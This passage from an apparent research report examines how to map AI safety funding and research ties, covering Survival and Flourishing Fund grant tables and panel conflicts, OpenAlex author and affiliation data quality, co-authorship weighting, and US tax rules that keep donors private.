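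An application needs an advance to be sure of reaching the panel, and more than 95 percent of the applications that past panels evaluated had one, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). A Speculator's budget grows or shrinks depending on how highly the panel rates the grants they approved. In SFF's example, someone starts with $200,000, approves a $50,000 grant and ends up with $249,000 after a good rating. This gives Speculators a reason to approve grants they expect the panel to like, so approval at both stages should not count as two independent judgements. The table doesn't show which Speculator approved a grant.

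The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has also published amounts that no donor had agreed to pay. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) shows what the panel would have recommended with another $5 million or $15 million. The evaluator METR, for example, would have received a further $220,000 with the extra $5 million, or $1,210,000 with the extra $15 million. SFF hoped that other donors would use the list, but a program that collects every SFF page could record these amounts as grants.

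### Moskovitz's share of the 2026 round

SFF expected to distribute between $14 million and $28 million in its main 2026 round, and its call for applications listed Tallinn as the only donor. The final figure was $63.64 million, partly because Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, joined Tallinn as a donor.

Adding up the 115 rows for that round gives this division:

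| Donor | Amount | Share of the rows' total |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, unconditional | $25.1m | 40% |
| Tallinn, matching pledges | $9.0m | 14% |
| Moskovitz | $29.0m | 46% |
| **Total** | **$63.1m** | |

The rows add up to about $0.5 million less than the announced total. Speculation grants that exceeded the panel's figure could explain the gap, as they did in 2025. Moskovitz appears in 70 rows and gives more than Tallinn in most of them, so the list, which used to show mainly Tallinn's giving, now shows two donors who give similar amounts.

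Lightcone has the largest recommendation of the round, at $3,682,000. Its rows over the years also show how much the description of one recipient can change:

| Round | Donor as listed | Organisation as listed | Receiving charity | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, third quarter | SFF DAF | LessWrong 2.0 | Center for Applied Rationality | $260,000 |
| 2021, first half | Tallinn | LessWrong | Center for Applied Rationality | $1,055,000 |
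| 2023, first half | Tallinn | Lightcone Infrastructure | Center for Applied Rationality | $1,733,000 |
| 2024 | Tallinn | Lightcone Infrastructure Inc. | Lightcone Infrastructure Inc. | $513,500 |
| 2026 | Tallinn | Lightcone Infrastructure | Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. | $178,000, plus $493,000 if matched |
| 2026 | Moskovitz | Lightcone Infrastructure | Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. | $3,011,000 |

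The last two lines are a single row in SFF's table. A map based only on the "Source" field would treat "Jaan Tallinn & Dustin Moskovitz" as one donor of the full amount. Splitting the amount shows that Moskovitz supplies 82 percent.

His $3,011,000 could also appear in Coefficient Giving's records. To check, an analyst would search its two databases of AI safety grants for an entry that names Lightcone, shows roughly that amount and is dated autumn 2026 or later. The databases might instead have one entry of about $29 million for the whole SFF round. If the analyst finds either entry, the map should record one grant with both SFF and Coefficient Giving as advisers.

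The absence of an entry in December 2026 would prove little, because Coefficient Giving often takes a few months to publish and SFF expected payments to continue until the end of the year. Moskovitz's name doesn't establish that Coefficient Giving was involved either, since he invested in Anthropic without it. The question could be settled from tax returns in the second half of 2027, but only if the money came from Good Ventures rather than a donor-advised fund.

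Until then, adding together Manifund's 2026 forecasts for SFF and Coefficient Giving could count up to $29 million twice. That is under 3 percent of Coefficient Giving's planned $1 billion but almost half of SFF's total. The overlap matters most when estimating how much safety funding is independent of Coefficient Giving's donors.

SFF also planned three smaller rounds for 2026, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2 million to $4 million each. Results were due by the end of November. These rounds will raise SFF's total for the year but add little to its AI safety funding.

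### Ties between the panel and the recipients

The 2025 panel included Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, the chief executive and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI received one of the largest recommendations in the same round, $1,607,000, all of it conditional on matching. A map of panel members and recipients would show this tie, and readers might infer that the two men had helped their own employer.

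The announcement breaks down each recommendation by track, while the home page shows only the total. Bourgon and Soares both sat on the Main Track, which recommended $46,000 for MIRI. The Freedom Track, whose members were Watson, Mowshowitz and one anonymous person, recommended the other $1,561,000, or 97 percent of the total.

Under SFF's rules for the second round of 2021, panel members declared their conflicts of interest at the start and the panel voted on each one. A member with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation but had to stay out of the discussion and could not recommend money for it. If the same rules applied in 2025, only the four members who did not work for MIRI recommended the Main Track's $46,000. The rules limit informal influence less, because SFF lets panel members and donors talk freely to each other outside the process.

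The Main Track also recommended $251,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, with half due to go to MIRI and half to Ashgro. This tie is weaker and easier to overlook. MIRI would receive its half for a project, not for its own general use. The announcement doesn't show whether the panel treated this as a conflict for Bourgon and Soares.

Five of the nine named members of SFF's 2025 panel were also on its list of Speculators. Under a separate rule for speculation grants, the software removes a panel member's scores for any grant that member approved as a Speculator, so nobody can increase their own budget by rating their own grants.

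Only 18 of the roughly 40 Speculators have made their names public, and SFF's table connects several of them to past grants. It lists $898,000 in 2021 for Andrew Critch's work at the University of California, Berkeley, $1 million that year for David Krueger's group at Cambridge, and $274,000 in 2023 for Roman Yampolskiy's at Louisville. It also lists a $200,000 "Unconditional gift" to Mowshowitz in 2024, a year in which he sat on the panel. These grants show that people in this field often act as both evaluators and recipients, but not that anyone approved money for themselves. The Speculator list dates from February 2025, after all four grants.

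The grant table doesn't show the roles that connect the people who run SFF to other organizations, so an analyst has to collect them from biographies and interviews. Critch co-founded SFF and is also president of BERI, which received a recommendation of $549,000 in 2026 and was the receiving charity for several other projects. Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone and is a Speculator, says in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that he built the S-Process. He describes SFF's managers as a small board of three people. According to biographies on SFF's website, a software engineer on its team was due to join Anthropic's fellowship for safety research in 2026.

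### The Long-Term Future Fund's database

SFF will not fund an individual who has no sponsor, so most researchers in its table are listed under a charity. The LTFF, by contrast, made many grants directly to individuals, for example to pay for a few months of study or a first research project, and its public database names many of these recipients.

The Long-Term Future Fund's grant list is useful for mapping people because it names individual recipients whom tax returns can leave out. The fund was part of Effective Ventures for most of its history, and Effective Ventures did not have to name individual recipients on Schedule I.

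Some database entries are anonymous. They still help with totals, but the analyst cannot connect the recipient to later jobs, papers or grants. A map should show these grants as payments from the fund to unknown recipients. Because ten anonymous grants could have gone to ten people or to one, a count of the LTFF's recipients should be a range.

The LTFF also used to publish payout reports in which its managers explained their reasons for individual grants. These reports lapsed, leaving only short descriptions in the database for later grants. The change resembles Coefficient Giving's move away from grant pages, but it is a bigger loss for mapping, because a first-time researcher may have left no other public trace of the project, whereas an institute's website usually explains what it does.

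Personal ties between managers and applicants are a particular concern for a fund that supports individuals in a small field. A manager posted a draft conflict-of-interest policy on a forum as *Request for feedback draft of a COI policy for the long term*. It was meant to supplement a general policy that covered a narrower class of conflicts, such as direct financial ones. The manager said he was not very attached to the draft, so it is evidence of the managers' concerns but not of the rules they followed.

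SFF's table shows some of the money that went into the LTFF:

| Round | Amount from Tallinn | Receiving charity as listed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, first half | $675,000 | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2021, second half | $1,417,000 | Center For Effective Altruism |
| 2023, second half | $692,000 | Effective Ventures Foundation USA |

These grants total $2,784,000. The LTFF pooled them with other donations and regranted the money, so an analyst can trace Tallinn's money to the fund but not to any particular researcher. Linking Tallinn directly to every LTFF recipient would wrongly imply that he chose them.

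The LTFF has closed, so its database is now a historical record, and the fund's successor may not follow the same publication rules. Anyone who depends on the old entries should keep a copy.

### The Future of Life Institute as recipient and donor

FLI is a US nonprofit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI and funds research on its risks. Tallinn is one of its founders. SFF's table lists $640,000 in grants to FLI between 2019 and 2020, in six rows under three donor labels. FLI next appears in the table in late 2023, as a donor, giving $1,548,000 to four organisations. The largest share, $769,000, went to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy group. In 2024 FLI gave another $1 million to five recipients in a round on devices that could be built into AI chips to enforce rules on their use.

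FLI could make this change because Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it a large holding of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu in 2021. FLI valued the gift at about $665 million, nearly three times the roughly $230 million that SFF has announced or listed in all its rounds since 2019.

FLI may not have had $665 million to spend. A charity records donated property at its value when the gift arrives, and a large holder of a volatile token can rarely sell everything at that price. If a charity received tokens worth $100 million and sold them over several months for $60 million, its tax return would still show a gift of $100 million, with the loss recorded elsewhere in the accounts. FLI's assets in later years are a better guide to what it could give away.

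The tax return shows the size of Buterin's gift to FLI, but his name comes from public statements by FLI and Buterin. Such statements are good evidence for the donors they mention, since neither side has much reason to invent a gift, but they don't rule out other large donors.

FLI publishes its own grants on its website, including research awards and fellowships. Grants it made through SFF could appear both there and in SFF's table, so an analyst should compare the recipient, year and amount to avoid counting them twice. SFF's table has the advantage of naming the charity that received the money. For the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, that was Founders Pledge, so a search of tax returns should start there.

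Some of FLI's fellowships are named after Vitalik Buterin. FLI runs the programme and chooses the fellows, so a researcher who thanks the "Vitalik Buterin Fellowship" in a paper has a tie to FLI, but software that reads acknowledgements could easily record Buterin as the funder.

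## Databases of research papers: co-authors, affiliations and funders

Research papers record ties that grant lists leave out. A paper names the people who worked on it, usually gives their employers and sometimes lists a funder. With a database of papers, an analyst can collect these details for thousands of people at once. OpenAlex, run by a US nonprofit, is a practical choice for outsiders because anyone can download and reuse the whole dataset for free.

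### How OpenAlex builds a record

OpenAlex starts with records made by other organisations. OpenAlex's *How it's built* lists the main suppliers, including Crossref and DataCite, which register permanent identifiers (DOIs) for papers and datasets; the preprint server arXiv; thousands of university repositories; and a discontinued Microsoft database. OpenAlex also reads publishers' web pages and more than 50 million free PDFs. It merges records that seem to describe the same paper, then uses software to guess which person each author name refers to and which organisation each affiliation means. A map of co-authors and their employers depends on both guesses.

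A researcher may sign one paper "J. Lee" and the next "Jin Lee", and other people may use the same two names. OpenAlex's *Disambiguation* describes six signals that help to tell them apart: similarity of names, shared co-authors, institutions, research topics, citations and ORCID, an identifier that researchers can register for. Two papers by "J. Lee" on the inner workings of language models, written with the same colleagues at the same university, would probably end up in one profile, while a J. Lee who studies crop diseases would get a separate one.

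These databases can split one person's papers across several profiles or merge different people into one. A split makes a researcher look less connected than they are. A merge is worse for anyone asking whether AI safety forms one network, because a single false profile can join two groups that have no real link. *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (OpenAlex, 2026) reports that OpenAlex split about 3.2 million wrongly merged profiles in early 2026 after finding conflicting ORCIDs in them. It had not yet fixed profiles shared by two people with completely different names. In May, a user reported in *Significant errors in author information* (Augustyn, 2026) that a paper's second author had the wrong first name in the bulk download and a profile that seemed to include someone else's biomedical research.

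ORCIDs would solve much of the problem of telling authors apart if more papers included them. OpenAlex tells developers that publishers supply one for only about 30 percent of recent works. OpenAlex can also merge records with different ORCIDs into one profile if the names, institutions and co-authors match.

One misplaced paper can also give a researcher an employer they never had, because OpenAlex computes an author's institutions from the papers linked to their profile (*Authors Overview*). OpenAlex also has a catch-all profile, A9999999999, for names it could not process and for people who asked it to remove their profiles. A program that treated this profile as a person would connect unrelated authors.

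### Affiliation text and institution identifiers

Authors describe their employers in free text, such as "MIT, Boston, USA". OpenAlex tries to match each description to an entry in the Research Organization Registry (ROR), a public list of organisations with an identifier for each. OpenAlex's *Institutions* puts the number of institutions at about 135,000, including companies and nonprofits.

OpenAlex replaced its matching software on 28 September 2026. The new version finds about 18 candidate institutions for each affiliation text, scores them and chooses none, one or several. It names exactly the right institutions for 89 percent of a random sample, up from 73 percent, according to OpenAlex's *Raw affiliation strings*. A tie between two organisations is reliable only if both matches are right. If errors were independent, the chance of that would have risen from 53 percent (0.73²) to 79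 percent (0.89²). Copies of the database made before late September contain the older matches.

Universities do better than these averages. In July 2026, OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* put precision (the share of the software's matches that are correct) above 98 percent and recall (the share of true affiliations that it finds) above 90 percent for most academic institutions. An outside study, *Accuracy of affiliation information in open bibliographic data sources*, looked at 4,548 publications that OpenAlex, but not a rival database, attributed to one university. It checked a random 30 by hand and found all of them correct, though a sample that small is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 10 percent.

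The software matches companies and small institutes less accurately because it has fewer of their papers to learn from and their names are often short and made of common words. A company called Optical Sciences has a ROR record, while the Optical Sciences Center at the University of Arizona does not, so OpenAlex credited some of the centre's papers to the company. After finding such errors, OpenAlex checked 192 organisations on government watch lists, which funders use to screen researchers for security risks. Among about 2.5 million affiliation texts linked to these organisations, it found 6,191 that belonged to unrelated bodies with similar names. That is about 0.25%, but the check covered only this kind of error, and the errors are concentrated in particular names.

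An analyst should look up every organisation in ROR before counting its papers. If a group has no record, OpenAlex may leave its papers unmatched, or match them to a parent body or an organisation with a similar name. Apollo Research, Redwood Research and Resolution all have names that could be confused with others. A small safety group may have no ROR identifier because nobody has asked for one. ROR adds organisations on request, and approved additions generally appear within four to six weeks, according to ROR's *General questions*.

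Young organisations had an extra disadvantage until this autumn, because OpenAlex had trained the main model in its old software in April 2023 and relied on backup steps to catch organisations that joined ROR later. The research group Timaeus, for example, started with Manifund's grants in August 2023, four months after that training. Projects housed inside a fiscal sponsor have a different problem, because their staff may put the project's name on a paper while ROR may list only the sponsor, or neither.

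OpenAlex keeps the original text, and searching it can get around these gaps. For the Hakai Institute, a small research body in Canada, OpenAlex combined searches for the matched institution, the raw affiliation text, funder acknowledgements and mentions in the full text. The searches found 1,684 candidate works, and someone then had to remove the irrelevant ones. The same method would also suit an organisation like FAR.AI, with searches for each spelling of its name.

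### From papers to a network

To build a co-authorship network, the analyst makes each author a node and links every pair who share a paper. A paper with *n* authors creates *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a three-author paper creates 3, while a report by 40 people at an AI company creates 780. In an unweighted network, that report counts as much as 260 three-author papers.

A common correction gives each pair on a paper a weight of 1/(*n* − 1). The strength of the tie between two people is then the sum of these weights over all the papers they share:

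*w* = Σ 1/(*n*ₚ − 1),

where *n*ₚ is the number of authors on paper *p*. Single-author papers create no pairs, so they drop out.

| | 3-author paper | 40-author paper |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 3 | 780 |
| Weight of each pair | 1/2 | 1/39, or about 0.026 |
| Total weight of one author's ties | 1 | 1 |
| Total weight of all pairs | 1.5 | 20 |

Under this scheme, each author divides one unit of collaboration per paper equally among their co-authors. Two people would need to appear together on 20 of the 40-author reports to have a stronger tie than two people who wrote one three-author paper. The correction assumes that everyone on a long paper worked equally closely with everyone else, which is rarely true. A five-person team inside a 40-author project may have met every day, but the tie between any two of its members still gets a weight of 1/39.

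The weighting matters even more for ties between organisations. If a report has 38 authors from an AI company and two from an outside evaluator, it creates 76 pairs linking the two organisations, while a paper by two company researchers and one from the evaluator creates 2. After weighting, the report contributes 76/39, or about 1.95, and the short paper contributes 1. An analyst who only wants to know how often the two organisations publish together can count joint papers instead, counting each paper once.

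OpenAlex queries can also omit data when author lists are very long. Fattori (2026) reported in *Affiliation loss in 100+ authors works* that automated queries for many papers at once leave out affiliations beyond the first 100 authors. A report with 300 authors has 44,850 pairs of authors, but the first 100 account for only 4,950 (11 percent). If the company's staff are listed first and outside testers last, the query would drop the ties between them, which are the ones a map-maker wants. The full download avoids this problem.

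### Missing institutions

*Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* (Jahn, December 2025) reported a large gap in the institution data. The study compared records for 13.5 million articles in a September 2025 copy of OpenAlex and in Walden, the rebuilt version released that November. The articles were published between 2018 and 2025 in the journals of 25 publishers, chosen because a Swedish library consortium had agreements with them.

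| Year of publication | Articles with an institution, September 2025 copy | Articles with an institution, Walden |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 95% | 84% |
| 2025 | 61% | 54% |

An article counted as covered if at least one of its authors had an institution listed, so the share with an institution listed for every author must be lower. The test did not measure whether the listed institutions were correct.

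Jahn thinks the main cause is that some publishers, including Elsevier and Springer Nature, do not pass affiliations to Crossref. Wiley does, and its coverage stayed stable. But coverage of Elsevier's older articles also fell between the two versions, which suggests technical faults at OpenAlex as well. In Walden, only 6.3 percent of Elsevier's 2025 articles had an institution listed. When Jahn looked up 500 of the articles without one a little later, about a quarter had an institution listed.

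OpenAlex has since made two large repairs. By April 2026 it had restored institution identifiers for about 20 million works by adding 23.9 million affiliation texts to a lookup table, and in September it introduced the new matching software. Coverage should be better than Jahn found, but measuring the improvement would require a new count. Both repairs work on affiliation text that OpenAlex already has, so neither helps where a publisher never supplied it.

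Author names did not disappear the way affiliations did, so a network of people is much more reliable than a network of organisations built from the same papers. Anyone charting ties over time needs to be especially careful, because a fall in joint papers by companies and nonprofits after 2023 might only reflect missing affiliations.

Commercial databases don't seem to have much better affiliation data than OpenAlex. In a November 2025 forum thread, *bad data quality for affiliations*, one user described comparing OpenAlex with hand-checked papers and commercial databases. About 80 percent of articles in OpenAlex had correct affiliations, most of the rest had none, and the commercial databases were broadly similar. This informal check suggests that missing affiliations are more common than wrong ones.

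### Funders named in papers

OpenAlex takes most of its funding information from papers' records and text, not from funders. It looks there for funders' names and grant numbers, then matches them to a list of about 45,000 funders, as OpenAlex's *Funders* explains. The data show which funders the authors thanked, but usually not how much money those funders gave.

The best recent test used 5,004 publications that resulted from Dutch Research Council grants, so every one should have had a funder listed. *Funding metadata in OpenAlex* (Kramer and de Jonge, 2026) found in February 2026 that OpenAlex listed a funder for 78.0 percent of them. Among the commercial databases, Scopus listed one for 78.1 percent, Dimensions for 81.1 percent and Web of Science for 83.1 percent. OpenAIRE, which is free like OpenAlex, listed one for 61.0 percent, according to *Open funding metadata* (Kramer, 2026).

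A paper passed this test if the database listed any funder, even one other than the Dutch council. When Kramer and de Jonge studied the same papers in Crossref in 2022, 67 percent had some funding information but only 53 percent correctly named the council. Kramer did not test whether the links to funders in OpenAlex and OpenAIRE were correct.

OpenAlex's result was still much better than when it relied on Crossref alone. Most of the gain came from reading the full text of articles. By February it had read 78 percent of the Dutch articles that were free on publishers' websites, but only 7 percent of those free only in a repository and none of those behind a paywall. If it treats preprints like other repository copies, it will have read few of the acknowledgements in AI safety papers. This could change quickly, because OpenAlex still has tens of millions of PDFs to process.

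Private AI safety funders may be missing for other reasons too. OpenAlex warns that the registries it uses for its list of funders may omit small ones. It also collects grant records directly from some funders' databases, but the 33 funders Kramer names are mostly national agencies. Wellcome and the Gates Foundation are the only private charities among them, and none of the 33 appears in Manifund's table of AI safety funders.

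An analyst has to search for each funder under every name it has used. Papers that list Open Philanthropy as a funder could be recorded separately from papers that list Coefficient Giving, its later name, until someone merges the two funder records. OpenAlex also stores no parent or subsidiary links between funders, so it would not connect either name to Good Ventures, the foundation that pays many of the grants. A researcher whose money came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund might thank the fund, Jaan Tallinn, the charity that sent the payment or nobody. The number of papers listed under a private funder is therefore a minimum for the number it funded.

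Funders could improve this data themselves. In an April 2026 guide, OpenAlex asks them to keep their ROR record up to date with all their names and to tell grantees how to acknowledge support. It suggests that donor-advised funds publish each grant's title, purpose, dates and recipient institution, but keep the donor's identity private, and the amount too if necessary. Publishing these details would help most with donor-advised money, which is the hardest to trace in tax returns.

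### Preprints, conference papers, company reports and forum posts

Jahn's figures can't be applied directly to AI safety because they come from journals, and much of the field publishes elsewhere. Elsevier's failure to share affiliations matters little for papers posted on arXiv or presented at machine learning conferences, but the data on those papers has other problems.

Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared the September 2025 copy of OpenAlex with one from February 2026, counting records for papers published from 2018 to 2024. Records with a conference as their main source fell by 42 percent, from 1.33 million to 0.77 million, while those with a repository rose from 7.1 million to 45.4 million. The counts don't show whether the conference papers were removed or only recategorized. Either way, an analyst who filters OpenAlex for conference papers will get a very different set depending on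 the version. The counts cover only records with a DOI, which many machine learning conference papers lack.

It is safer to start from a conference's own list of papers and use OpenAlex to add details. Roytburg and Miller worked this way for their network of safety and ethics researchers. They took most of their papers from two specialist indexes of computer science and language research, and used OpenAlex only to find missing abstracts, as one of three sources.

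COMET (2026) trained a small language model to extract authors' affiliations from preprints and ran it on everything on arXiv up to December 2025. The results are free to use and could fill gaps where OpenAlex has a preprint but no institution for it. They don't cover the past year, and the extracted names still have to be matched to organisations.

Company reports reach OpenAlex if someone posts them to arXiv or another repository, or registers a DOI. A report that exists only on the company's website may never appear there. Forum posts are even less likely to appear, although AI safety researchers often publish early results and criticise each other's work on forums such as LessWrong. A database of papers will therefore miss some collaborations and include others only months later, when a post becomes a preprint. Outside testers often report on a company's model in the company's own documents,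 so these omissions affect some of the ties between evaluators and companies that readers most want to see.

### What a co-authorship map of AI safety found

Roytburg and Miller's study is the most detailed map of this kind. They examined whether people who work on AI safety, such as keeping advanced systems under control, collaborate with people who work on AI ethics, such as preventing discrimination. They sorted 6,442 conference papers using lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. Of these papers, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both. They classified an author as safety or ethics if all of that author's papers matched only that field's terms, and as mixed otherwise.

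In the resulting network of 4,564 authors, 83.1 percent of ties stayed within one community. The share was 73.5 percent for ties involving safety authors and 68.2 percent for ties involving ethics authors. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels 1,000 times and found that this much separation was very unlikely to arise by chance.

The headline figure probably overstates the separation. The three percentages are consistent if the calculation leaves out every tie to a mixed author, and mixed authors make up 51 percent of the network. A fairer reading is that people who publish only on one side rarely write with people who publish only on the other, while half the network has some connection to both. That connection can be slight, since a single ethics keyword in a safety paper is enough to classify its authors as mixed.

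The study also found that the best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, compared with 52.9 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. They conclude that exchange between the fields depends on a few brokers, but the shuffled result shows that most of the concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors, whatever their subject. The evidence on distance is clearer, as 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent under random labels.

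These results depend heavily on what counts as safety. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) uses a narrower definition, centred on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems, and puts work on the robustness of ordinary models in a separate category. Only 27.3 percent of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had matched as safety met this definition. Silva's collection of 69,290 papers from ten conferences contained 2,182 safety papers, or 3 percent. A map of AI safety funders would probably need the narrower definition, because much of the work that matches a word like "robustness" has no connection to those funders or the nonprofits they support.

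Roytburg and Miller's map also contains only people and papers. To find out whether companies, nonprofits and funders are connected, an analyst would have to add the authors' employers and funding sources, with all the gaps described above. The analyst would also need to weight the ties differently. In this study, each paper two people write together strengthens their tie by the same amount, regardless of how many others are on it, so a pair on a 40-author paper gets the same tie as a pair on a two-author paper.

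### Industry ties and influence

Many papers include a statement of competing interests, which readers can compare with the authors' recorded affiliations. Suppose a university researcher declares no ties to industry in 2026, but their OpenAlex profile lists an AI company in 2024. The researcher may have left out something relevant, or the job may have ended before the period the publisher asks about. OpenAlex may also have merged their profile with someone else's or misread an affiliation.

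To tell these apart, the analyst should open the paper that supplied the company's name, read the original affiliation text, and check the researcher's CV and the publisher's disclosure rules. OpenAlex gives similar advice to people who screen researchers for security risks. In that work, a false match can delay a grant or start an inquiry into a relationship that never existed. Wrongly accusing someone in public of hiding a tie could do comparable damage.

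The comparison also misses many ties, because a researcher who advises a company, owns its shares or uses its free computing credits may never list it as an affiliation. The researcher's own statement is often the only public source for these ties, so there is nothing to check it against. A count of undeclared ties from paper databases could easily be wrong in either direction, since it can include false matches and omit real ties.

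A shared paper is good evidence that its authors took part in the same project, particularly if there are only a few of them, but much weaker evidence of who influenced it. When an evaluator and an AI company publish together, the company may have chosen the question and approved the text, or it may only have provided access to a model in return for having its engineers listed. The author list would look the same either way. A statement of who did what, or a published agreement on access and review, is much better evidence of control.

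Two organisations with no shared papers may still not be independent. A company can pay an evaluator, restrict what the evaluator publishes or hire its staff without any company employee becoming a co-author. Publication dates can also mislead, since a paper may come out a year after the work and still give an author's former employer. If that author moved from a nonprofit to a company before publication, the two organisations could look like partners when they had only employed the same person at different times.

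## Donors the records do not name

The gap in data on private donations is deliberate, because US law lets most nonprofits keep their donors' names from the public. Many of the gaps in databases of research papers, by contrast, are errors, and better software could fix some of them.

Charities must report their large donors to the IRS on Schedule B of their tax return, which lists each donor's name, address and gifts for the year. The threshold is usually $5,000, though a charity with broad public support can leave out anyone who gave 2 percent or less of the year's contributions. A public charity can remove the names from the copy it makes public, but a private foundation has to leave them in.

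### Routes that keep a name private

| How the donor gives | What US tax records show the public | Where the donor's name might still appear |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to a public charity | The charity's total contributions | An announcement, or the charity's application for tax exemption |
| Through their own private foundation | The foundation, the recipient and the amount | The foundation's Form 990-PF |
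| Through a donor-advised fund | A grant from the charity that holds the account | A statement by the donor or recipient |
| Through a limited liability company | Nothing from the company, which files no Form 990 | The company's website or a state company register |
| As an individual living abroad | Nothing from the donor | A statement by the donor or recipient |
| To an advocacy group under section 501(c)(4) | The group's total contributions | Election filings, in some cases, or the donor's own statement |

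Donors can combine these routes. An engineer could put $2 million into a limited liability company with a neutral name and have the company give it to an advocacy group. The public would not learn the engineer's name or the company's name from the group's return.

Advocacy groups under section 501(c)(4), such as the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, offer donors the most privacy. They once had to give the IRS their large donors' names in confidence, but a 2020 rule, reprinted in Tax Notes' *IRS Publishes Final Regs on Exempt Organization Donor Disclosures*, ended that requirement. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) tell these groups to write "N/A" in the name column. The groups must still keep the names and give them to the IRS if asked.

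A gift to such a group can still become public if the donor announces it. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million donation to Public First Action, an advocacy group that works on AI policy, bringing its total to $40 million. US tax law did not require the group to name Anthropic. Anthropic says the money is only for public education and policy work and cannot be used to influence elections. The Transformer article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes Public First Action as a backer of candidates who support AI safety regulation. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.) These can both be true if the group keeps Anthropic's money separate, but its tax return won't show how it spent each donor's gift.

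Two documents sometimes help identify a charity's donors. The first is its application for tax exemption, since the IRS treats any donors' names in it as public. Many AI safety nonprofits are only a few years old, so an application that names early backers could still be useful. The second is the public copy of Schedule B. Gift amounts on it are generally open to inspection unless they would identify the donor, and an analyst can compare them with funders' grant lists. However, public copies often omit the amounts too.

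### What Schedule A reveals about large donors

Schedule A shows how much a charity depends on large donors without naming them. Under the usual test in the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025), at least a third of a charity's support over five years must come from governments, other public charities and the general public. A charity with at least 10 percent can also qualify as a public charity if other facts show public backing. A charity that fails every available test becomes a private foundation, and its donors' names become public.

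Each donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2 percent of the charity's total support. Suppose a charity received $10 million over five years, with $6 million from one donor and the rest from people who gave less than $200,000 each. The 2 percent limit is $200,000, so the large donor adds $5.8 million of excess contributions. Public support is therefore

($10 million − $5.8 million) / $10 million = 42 percent.

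A charity that passes the public support test reports two figures on its public tax return: its percentage of public support and the total amount by which individual donors' gifts exceeded 2 percent of its support. It keeps the list of those donors in its own files. One donor could supply almost 69 percent of the money before the charity's public support fell below the test's one-third threshold.

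A reader can partly reverse this calculation. If all the charity's support is donations and *k* donors exceeded the limit, their combined share of support is

1 − *P* + 0.02*k*,

where *P* is the public support share. With *P* at 0.42 and one large donor, the result is 60 percent. But the return doesn't show how many large donors there were. In the IRS's sample list, six donors gave a combined $199,000 to a charity with $600,000 in total support. The limit is $12,000 each, so the excess is $127,000. A single donor who gave $139,000 would produce the same figure.

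If the $6 million donor gave through a donor-advised fund instead, the excess would fall to zero and public support would rise from 42 to 100 percent. The 2 percent limit does not apply to gifts from publicly supported charities, and the charities that hold donor-advised funds generally qualify. Coefficient Giving likewise advises grantees that money from its donor-advised funds counts as public support.

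A low percentage is therefore good evidence that a charity depends on a few large donors, but a charity with a high percentage may also depend on them. AI safety groups are especially likely to have misleadingly high percentages because so much of the field's money passes through donor-advised funds.

Three other parts of the schedule are useful for AI safety:

- New charities do not report a percentage for their first five years. They still have to fill in the dollar amounts above it, so a reader can usually do the division.
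- Fees for a charity's services have their own line. If AI companies paid a nonprofit evaluator for testing, the return would show its total fees over five years but not who paid them.
- A charity can exclude an unexpected gift that is large enough to endanger its public status. It must then list the amount, without the donor's name, and an analyst can look for a matching announcement.

Small charities that file the shorter Form 990-EZ also complete Schedule A, which may be the only public evidence of how concentrated a small advocacy charity's funding is.

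### How much Longview and Macroscopic itemise

Manifund estimates that Longview Philanthropy moved about $60 million in 2025 and Macroscopic about $30 million. Only a small part of that money appears in public lists with a recipient and an amount.

Longview's one public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund, received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Longview published a report on the fund's six grants that year. If those grants totalled roughly what donors gave, Longview itemised about 2.5 percent of its $60 million total, or at most 3 percent of the "over $50 million" total given in the post.

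Even those lists have gaps. Longview Philanthropy's summary of the fund's 2024 grants lists about $1.3 million in grants, including $733,000 to "Six EU civil society organisations" for emergency work on the EU's AI law. It does not name the six or list how much each received. It names the other four recipients, including the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which received $150,000 to place technical experts in government.

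This small source is closing. Longview Philanthropy explains on its *Emerging Challenges Fund* page that running a public fund took sustained attention and that Longview's strength is advising major donors. The fund had granted more than $3.5 million since August 2022, and Longview plans to publish a final report in late 2026.

The larger private funds disclose much less. An earlier version of Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* page reported that the fund raised $20 million and paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025. It didn't name the organisations. A later version keeps the number of organisations but drops both dollar figures. Longview offers the full report to people considering a donation of more than $100,000. It says keeping such reports private lets it support riskier or confidential projects.

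Tax returns do not fill the gap, because donors pay some recommended grants from their own foundations or donor-advised funds, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* page. Impala's *LONGVIEW PHILANTHROPY USA INC*, an AI-written summary on a data vendor's site, reports that Longview's US charity made five grants in 2024. They totaled $455,100, less than 1% of what Longview directed in 2025. The summary lists $116,300 for Horizon, which does not match the $150,000 from the public fund, so an analyst would need to check whether these are separate grants or parts of the same one.

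Grants to Longview are easier to find than grants it recommends. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy* page lists several grants to Longview, the largest of which was $15,961,273 for general support in October 2024. A map built from public lists could therefore show Longview mainly as a recipient.

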